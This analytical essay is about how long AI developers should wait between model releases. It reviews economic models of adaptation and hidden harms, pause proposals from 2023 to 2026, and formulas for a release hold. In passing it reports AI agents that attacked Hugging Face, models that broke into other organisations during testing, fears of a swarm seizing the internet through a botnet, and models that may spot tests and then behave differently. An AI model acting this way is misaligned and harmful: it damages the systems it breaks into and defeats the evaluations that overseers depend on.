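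A firm that automates needs fewer hours for each thing it makes. Its costs fall, so it can sell more, and entrepreneurs launch products that were not worth attempting before. If existing businesses could expand instantly, automation wouldn't reduce the total hours of paid work, but they need time to grow, so hours fall first and recover later. In Esposito and Zhang's model, paid hours fall by 4.6% when the whole gain arrives at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, which they consider closer to how firms have adopted AI, hours fall by about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

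The sudden fall is about eighteen times as deep, but this is only limited support for spacing releases, because Esposito and Zhang varied how quickly firms adopted the technology, not when models were released. If a developer released everything on one day and firms took seven years to put it to use, the fall would still be shallow. Holding each model back for six months would mainly postpone the fall by six months. Release dates would have this large an effect only if customers started using each new model as soon as it came out. Some do, especially when a new model arrives inside software they already use, as when ChatGPT began choosing for its users when to "think".

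The model also has a single representative household, so it can't show who loses. Total hours could fall by only a quarter of a percent while clerks lost much of their work, if other people found enough new work. Lehr and Restrepo's estimates are a better guide to the effect on clerks.

Esposito and Zhang also show why a hold could delay new jobs as well as job losses. From 1982 to 1998, as computers spread through the American economy, newly founded firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of all workers on payrolls. If AI follows the same pattern, much of the new work will come from firms that don't exist yet, and their founders cannot build products on an unreleased model. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find 10–20% more new businesses in industries where AI is well suited to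 the work of starting a company.

In American payroll records up to the first quarter of 2026, job growth was not noticeably different in industries more exposed to language models than in less exposed ones. Esposito and Zhang point out that their model predicts this when adoption is slow, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

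The labor-market models assume that everyone can see the harm as it happens. Some harms may stay hidden until much of society depends on the technology, which is a different reason to go slowly.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause harms that nobody knows about yet. They call the discovery of such harms a disaster, and their examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Secondary schools, for instance, might find that chatbots harm pupils' learning but be unable to get rid of them. The damage is greater if the technology is more capable by then.

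Each year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If μ is the probability that the hidden harm exists and λ is the yearly rate at which it would come to light, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch when its gain this year exceeds

μ × λ × η × *L*

where η is the chance that it would be unable to switch back and *L* is the value of everything it would then lose. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the chance of a sector being trapped in the first year is only 0.5%. But a trapped sector suffers the damage for ever. If the damage is three times its output, *L* comes to about 190 times what it produces in a year. The expected loss from using the new technology for the first year is therefore nearly a whole year's output, and the sector should wait.

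With these numbers, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and in almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The better technology spreads more slowly because its possible damage grows faster and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

The 40- and 60-year results depend heavily on values that Acemoglu and Lensman chose for illustration. They set the initial probability of disaster at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and assumed damage of between one and five times a sector's output. Their formula for learning is more useful for judging release intervals, because it shows how much can be learned during a wait of a given length. The table applies it to three kinds of hidden harm, each with a starting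 probability of 20%. Only the first row uses their own rate.

| Average time for the harm to appear, if it exists | Probability after 57 quiet days | After six quiet months | After two quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 19.9% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| 2 years | 18.8% | 16.3% | 8.4% |
| 3 months | 11.8% | 3.3% | Almost zero |

A six-month hold reveals almost nothing about a harm that takes twenty years to appear. It is much more useful for finding problems that would appear within months, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

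All these figures depend on the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made it mostly for simplicity. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere, but accept that early adoption might speed up learning.

Gans (2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examined what happens if regulators learn about harms from real-world use. He found that this generally favours faster adoption, because harms appear sooner and regulators can react sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible.

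The disagreement is therefore more about how people learn than about how much risk to accept. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 100,000. A thousand testers would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one case, however long the developer waited before a wider release. A million users would see about ten cases, and a regulator collecting reports could spot the pattern. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people would eventually discover the same fault even if nobody used the chatbot.

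Each assumption fits some AI risks. A developer can discover a dangerous ability before release, because its own staff and testers use the model. For example, the attack on Hugging Face exposed a danger in models that OpenAI had not released. But a developer cannot learn how customers react to a chatbot by waiting without releasing it. Detecting damage to pupils' skills requires both many users and several years, because the effect on a child's writing is not visible after one term.

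Some releases are also easier to reverse than others. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Fable, but it can't withdraw an open-weight one. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for a hosted model whose faults show up quickly in use, and Acemoglu and Lensman's is strongest for a change that a sector could not undo. Schools fall between these cases because they can cancel a subscription, but their pupils may still use chatbots at home.

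Acemoglu and Lensman find that even where waiting is best, the right length of wait can differ by sector. In their model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and the ideal remedy is a tax set separately for each sector. If that is impractical, a government can let the sectors with the least potential for harm choose when to adopt the technology and ban it in the others until a fixed date. A hospital might then have to wait for years while an advertising agency used the same model from the first day. A common release interval would delay both equally.

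### Speed limits and trial releases

People learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it, so a regulator needs a rule that works with either kind of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up its technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and it can't scale back down. It learns both by scaling up and as time passes. The regulator may know less than the company. The company also gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly.

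Koh and Sanguanmoo found that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company may have learned in private. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The company pays no tax or fine as long as it stays under the cap.

The regulator doesn't need to know why a company is going slower than the limit, because the company is keener on the technology than the public is, and news bad enough to make it slow down would worry the public as well. The limit constrains only a company that wants to go too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that, for a technology with a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that has the same guarantee and that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway through.

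They then extended the model to include the argument that going slowly can give society time to reduce the harm, for example by passing laws or developing vaccines. They represent this as a chance in each period that a harmful technology becomes safe, and the adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. How long to wait then depends on that chance. Suppose hospitals have a 10% chance each month of finishing the defences they need. After three months, the chance that they have finished is 27%. If their chance is 10% a year, it is less than 3% after three months, so the same wait achieves almost nothing.

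The extension assumes that society is at least as good at reducing harm when the technology is small in scale as when it is large. That is reasonable for hospitals, which can repair their networks while an attack tool is still rare, but less so for teachers, who adapt mostly by using a model, so a tighter cap could slow their adaptation.

Like the proposed cap on training compute, a speed limit of this kind doesn't fix how often a company releases models. The LessWrong contributor's cap would stay at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year regardless of what anyone learned, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's would change with the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't suggest a number for their cap or say who should set it or how to enforce it.

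They also think the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause now looks premature, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

A regulator can also learn from a small release before deciding on a large one. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a developer first gives its product to a limited number of users. The trial may reveal how harmful the product is, and the regulator then either approves it for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The probability that the trial is informative is

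(μ₁ ÷ κ)^α

where μ₁ is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number that would make an answer certain, and α is less than one. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 100 people has a 10% chance of giving an answer and one with 2,500 people has a 50% chance. The first few users therefore teach the most, which is why a small trial is worth running even when a full release looks too dangerous. When the likely harm is small compared with the benefit, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should skip the trial and allow a full release.

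They prefer this procedure to a tax because developers and regulators may disagree about the danger. If both held the same beliefs, charging developers for the damage they caused would lead them to take as much care as society wanted. But a developer who is convinced that its product is harmless expects to pay nothing, so the threat of a charge doesn't restrain it. A limit on the number of users restrains even that developer.

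When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the idea, people often thought it implausible that companies would limit a release to learn about its risks. The researchers now cite Project Glasswing as an example. The match is only partial, because Glasswing's main purpose was to repair software and no regulator used the results to decide on a wider release.

The procedure works only if the developer can undo the trial. If it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and ban the rest. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to happen before the developer published the parameters.

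A trial also has to run long enough for the harm to appear. In the model, the harm seen during the trial equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so early results are noisy but correct on average. A trial of a medical chatbot might come close to this. For unemployment, early results could be badly misleading. The first 500 firms to use an AI bookkeeper might keep all their staff to check its work, then dismiss them three years later. The model's first period has no set length in months, so Guerreiro and colleagues give no guidance on how long a regulator should wait.

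### Which results apply to release intervals

The models slow different things, and only some of these resemble a decision about when to release the next AI model.

| Model | What the government or company changes | Consequence for the time between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo, tax | The price of using automation | None, because it slows adoption |
| Lehr and Restrepo, slower progress | The speed of technical improvement | Against a general slowdown, at least for past automation |
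| Esposito and Zhang | The years an improvement takes to reach workplaces | Relevant only where customers adopt at once |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | The date when each sector may adopt | Supports waits by sector, not one wait for all |
| Gans | The speed of adoption | Against long holds when people learn about harms from use |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The size of the step allowed in each period | Limits the pace, but gives no number |
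| Guerreiro and colleagues | The number of users in a trial | Supports a trial before full release, but gives no length |

The last two, the speed limit and the trial, come closest to spacing releases, since a company could apply them to its next model. A speed limit restricts what a developer may do in a given period, and a trial splits one release into two. In both, the timing depends on what people learn, so a risky model might wait a year and a minor update might not wait at all. Neither supports a fixed interval between all releases.

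None of these economic models tests the claim that adjusting to several levels of AI at once does extra harm. Each covers a single technology, which improves smoothly, arrives once or goes through one trial. Lehr and Restrepo's clerk has to change jobs only once, and her new job is permanently safe from automation. If the next AI model could take over that job too, her losses would be larger than they estimate, and longer intervals between releases might help more. But if firms skipped some of the AI models in between, fewer clerks would have to change jobs twice.

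The models of hidden harm also leave out rival developers. Koh and Sanguanmoo, like Guerreiro and colleagues, model one company facing one regulator. A rival abroad could cut short any wait the regulator imposed.

Only Lehr and Restrepo work out a timetable from a measured speed of adaptation, using Colombia's tariff cuts. Before 1990, tariffs and other barriers typically added about 75% to the price of imported manufactured goods, and close to 120% for clothing and shoes. By 1992 the government had cut this to about 25% for most industries. Lehr and Restrepo estimated that Colombian workers moved to other industries at a rate of 3% a year. At that rate, they calculated, the government should have lowered the tariffs gradually and still had a quarter of the original protection in place in 2000. The actual two-year timetable would have been right only if workers had moved at about 20% a year,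 a rate at which half would have moved within three and a half years.

The method could in principle work for AI if Colombia's reallocation rate were replaced with the rate for workers displaced by AI. But a tariff is a tax on use, and Colombia's government could lower it on any schedule it chose while foreign factories kept improving. The equivalent for AI would be a tax on its use that the government gradually reduced while companies could keep releasing new models.

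## How the length of an interval has been justified

Lehr and Restrepo could judge Colombia's timetable because they had estimated how fast its workers changed industries. None of the best-known proposals for slowing AI is based on such an estimate, and most of their supporters wanted the extra time mainly for purposes other than helping society adapt.

### Six months in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to speed up work on regulators, auditing, liability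 and institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption. They also hoped for an "AI summer" that would give society a chance to adapt.

Adaptation was part of the case from the start, but the signatories didn't explain why they asked for six months, and the tasks on their list take very different amounts of time. European negotiators already had a draft AI law in March 2023 and still needed until December to agree on it, more than two months after a six-month pause would have ended. The pause also covered only training, so companies could have kept releasing models no more powerful than GPT-4. The LessWrong contributor who wanted to cap training compute that year did estimate an adjustment time, 5 to 10 years, but didn't derive the cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from it.

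### Two weeks, then four

In 2026 a contributor to an online forum proposed that the leading companies agree on a minimum gap between each company's successive frontier releases. The gap would grow with each release, perhaps starting at two weeks and increasing by two weeks each time, up to a ceiling of 12 or 24 weeks. Only the first public release of a model above an agreed level of capability or computing power would count, so companies could still ship patches and small updates.

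The contributor chose short intervals because rivals might accept them. A company that agrees to wait a fortnight loses little to its competitors, and if one company cheats, the others can shorten their intervals again. The contributor took nuclear arms control as the model, where the New START treaty gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its limits. Release dates are also public, so they are much easier to check than computing power. The contributor wanted companies to use the time for outside testing, external review and published summaries of each model's risks. The contributor counted time for society to adapt as a further benefit but did not estimate how much time it needs.

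The first steps would have changed almost nothing in 2026. OpenAI's releases were 57 days apart on average, longer than any of the first four minimum gaps of two, four, six and eight weeks. The agreement would first have delayed an OpenAI model after more than seven months, when the minimum gap reached ten weeks. If OpenAI otherwise kept to its usual pace, it would not begin its first 24-week wait for nearly three years. Anthropic, with one main release every 40 days, would have been delayed sooner, at the third gap, but only by two days. If some of these releases were too minor to count, the delays would start later still.

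The scheme is easy to sign because it starts slowly, but for the same reason a school or hospital would get hardly any extra time in the years for which the contributor wanted it.

### "An extra year or two"

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In its central sentence, quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, they argued that the world might need "the option to buy time" while companies and governments dealt with new dangers, improved security and supervised AI more closely. Because the signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, they didn't have to say how long a delay should last, and they gave no length in that sentence.

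Two months later, Amodei (2026) did mention a length in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believed that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He had changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

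Public deliberation came second. He wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology and that more time for this is surely good, but he didn't estimate how much time it takes. His figure of a year or two is close to the 11 to 21 months that Illinois and New York needed to get from a first bill to a first legal duty, but that looks like a coincidence, since his argument for the figure is about alignment.

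An extra year or two is a total delay, which has to be converted into a slower pace to work out the interval between releases. If models would reach the critical level in *T* months at full speed, and developers want *D* extra months, they have to advance at *T* ÷ (*T* + *D*) of full speed. Suppose the critical level is the swarm Amodei fears, 6 to 12 months away. An extra year then means advancing at between a third and half of full speed, and two extra years means between a fifth and a third. If each release remained as big a step as before, OpenAI's average gap between releases would grow from 57 days to between 114 and 285.

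That is much longer than two weeks, and it would be hard to do alone. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down as well. His essay ends with a call for global coordination. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees about the purpose of a delay but thinks developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Neither measures how long alignment research takes, and it isn't clear that anyone could.

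Amodei also thinks the 2023 pause "made little sense", because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair objection to the pause as a safety measure, but it doesn't apply to a pause for adaptation. In March 2023 New York's schools were still blocking ChatGPT, and teachers could have used six months to adapt.

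### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some of their work that year, but for much shorter periods. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that put them under pressure. Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of its models had broken into other organisations during testing.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | Stated purpose |
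|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | One kind of training for its latest models | Two weeks | Stronger security after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks | Security and alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had added safeguards | Safety and security |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |
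| Anthropic, November | Use of newly trained models in AI research | 14 days per model | Trying out a waiting period |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until safeguards keep up | Safety and security |

Short pauses are easier to justify than long ones. A company that has found a hole in its test environment knows roughly what it has to repair, and it can restart when the repair works. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is spending its six-week pause moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and setting up computing systems that protect its models better from theft. The length of a pause like this is based on the company's own work, so it has no bearing on how long a school needs to adapt.

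According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That reasoning concerns Anthropic's competitive position rather than how much the delay slows AI. In Lifland's model, postponing pretraining by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

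A shorter wait can gain more time if it applies to every model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes "speed limits" on AI that builds its own successors. The law would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the period substantially. Lifland calculates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. He stresses that these are medians of very wide ranges. Even the longest of these delays, five months, would let only about 1% of displaced workers move to equally good jobs at the rate for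 routine work.

In mid-September, after the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed Amodei's first essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody involved had said which forthcoming model would be delayed as a result. By December, Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January, though Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying that it could slip further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company also has its 14-day period for internal use. It has set a condition for public releases but no date. No company has yet set a date based on how long people outside the industry need to adapt.

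### Working out an interval

It is possible to start from the other end. Pick the adaptation that matters, list the steps it needs, and find the longest sequence in which each step has to wait for the one before. Steps that can run side by side don't add to the total, so the slowest of them sets the pace. Then subtract whatever people can do before the release, and any time that passes between the release and the harm. In symbols,

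*H* = *N* − *P* − *A*

where *H* is the release hold, *N* is the time the adaptation needs, *P* is the preparation people can do before the planned release date, and *A* is the time before the released model starts to do harm. If *H* comes out negative, there is no reason to wait.

Suppose a new model finds many flaws in the firewalls that hospitals use. The makers have to write fixes before hospitals can install them. Project Zero's 2021 average for writing a fix was 52 days, and Verizon's figure for repairing half of the flaws was about 55 days, so *N* is about 107 days. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a developer gave the firewall makers access during a similar period, *P* would be 42 days. Criminals start quickly, so *A* is close to zero, and the hold is about 65 days.

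AI can now write some fixes in under an hour. Allowing a week for writing and testing fixes shortens the hold to 20 days. But closing 92% of the flaws, which took organisations a year, would lengthen it to 330 days.

| Aim | Writing fixes | Installing them | Done before release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close half of the flaws, fixes at 2021 speed | 52 days | 55 days | 42 days | 65 days |
| Close half of the flaws, AI writes the fixes | 7 days | 55 days | 42 days | 20 days |
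| Close 92% of the flaws, AI writes the fixes | 7 days | 365 days | 42 days | 330 days |

These sums are rough because they add an average to a median and the installation figures predate the models of 2026. Once AI writes the fixes, nearly all of *N* is the time hospitals take to install them, so paying for spare equipment would shorten the hold more than better AI would. The eleven-month hold in the last row is out of reach, since open-weight models catch up in six or seven months. Even a 20-day hold might need an agreement between companies, since OpenAI released a rival to Mythos Preview 16 days after Anthropic announced it.

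The hold needs to cover only the model's hacking abilities. An accountant could have the rest on the first day.

Suppose a model can do most of a bookkeeper's work, and a region has 10,000 bookkeepers. Its colleges can retrain only 2,500 a year, and retraining is the slowest step, so *N* is four years. If the developer gives a year's warning, the colleges use that year to retrain people, and employers typically take two years to switch, the hold is 4 − 1 − 2, or one year. If the government paid for twice as many college places, *N* would be two years and no hold would be needed.

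If the aim is for half of the bookkeepers to find equally good work or retire, rather than only earn a certificate, the only measured times come from earlier shocks. For the automation of routine jobs, *N* is about 15 years, and subtracting the same three years leaves a hold of 12. For a one-year hold to be long enough for half of them to move, with no warning and no lag in adoption, bookkeepers would have to leave at a rate of about 69% a year, about 26 times the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimated for routine workers. Under either aim, freelancers would need longer holds than employees, because their clients can switch within months, which makes *A* nearly zero.

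The two labour figures, one year and twelve years, come from the same method and differ because they use different definitions of "adapted". Choosing a definition is a political decision that can't be made using the method. But anyone who uses the method has to state their definition, whereas someone can propose "at least six months" without giving one.

### A date or a condition

The 65 days in the cyber case are a forecast of how long hospitals will take to close half of the flaws. A regulator could instead write a rule that lets the developer sell the hacking functions once hospitals have closed half of the flaws.

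Rules of this kind have been proposed for the safety of models. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and on similar models. Other developers would be told and would stop too, and all would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. They pointed out that earlier calls for a moratorium were not triggered by a failed test. But they left the thresholds to others, and called the definition of failure one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme.

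OpenAI's proposals of November 2026 have the same gap. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the figures he published on a logarithmic scale, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with major new abilities in hacking and mathematics appearing below 0.8. Reuters, as cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), reported that he did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*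 that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Nobody seems to have drafted an equivalent threshold for hospitals or schools.

Companies can cheat under either type of rule. A company under a fixed calendar can call a major model a minor update, give "restricted" access to thousands of paying customers, or keep training through the wait and release something much bigger at the end. Even honest companies would have trouble counting releases, since Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model sold under two names.

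If an interval lasts until a condition is met, people can dispute what counts as meeting it. The developer has an interest in choosing easy defences, and in counting a hospital as protected when it has bought a security tool but not switched it on. A developer could get around a limit based on perplexity, because perplexity describes only the first stage of training and later stages can make the same model much more capable. This is presumably why Pachocki wanted other measurements as well. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests, so a model might pass one and behave differently afterwards.

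*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims to follow. These evaluators could tell whether a model is new or just renamed, but not whether a hospital in another country had updated its firewalls. The makers of the firewalls could often check that.

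The people who are supposed to adapt also have less chance to game a fixed interval than a condition for release. If a model cannot be released until hospitals are ready, a hospital short of money has less reason to hurry, and a profession that expects to lose work to the model has a good reason never to be ready.

Project Zero's 90-day deadline for software makers handles both problems fairly well. The publication date depends on the maker's progress, but only up to the 90-day limit, which makes delay pointless. In the firewall case, a regulator could let the developer release the hacking functions once half of the flaws are closed or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Anthropic's delay to pretraining has a six-week minimum instead of a maximum, and the company can extend it until it decides it is satisfied.

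A rule with an upper limit does little for the bookkeepers, because any limit a developer would accept would expire years before half of them had found equally good work. In practice, the limit would always determine the release date.
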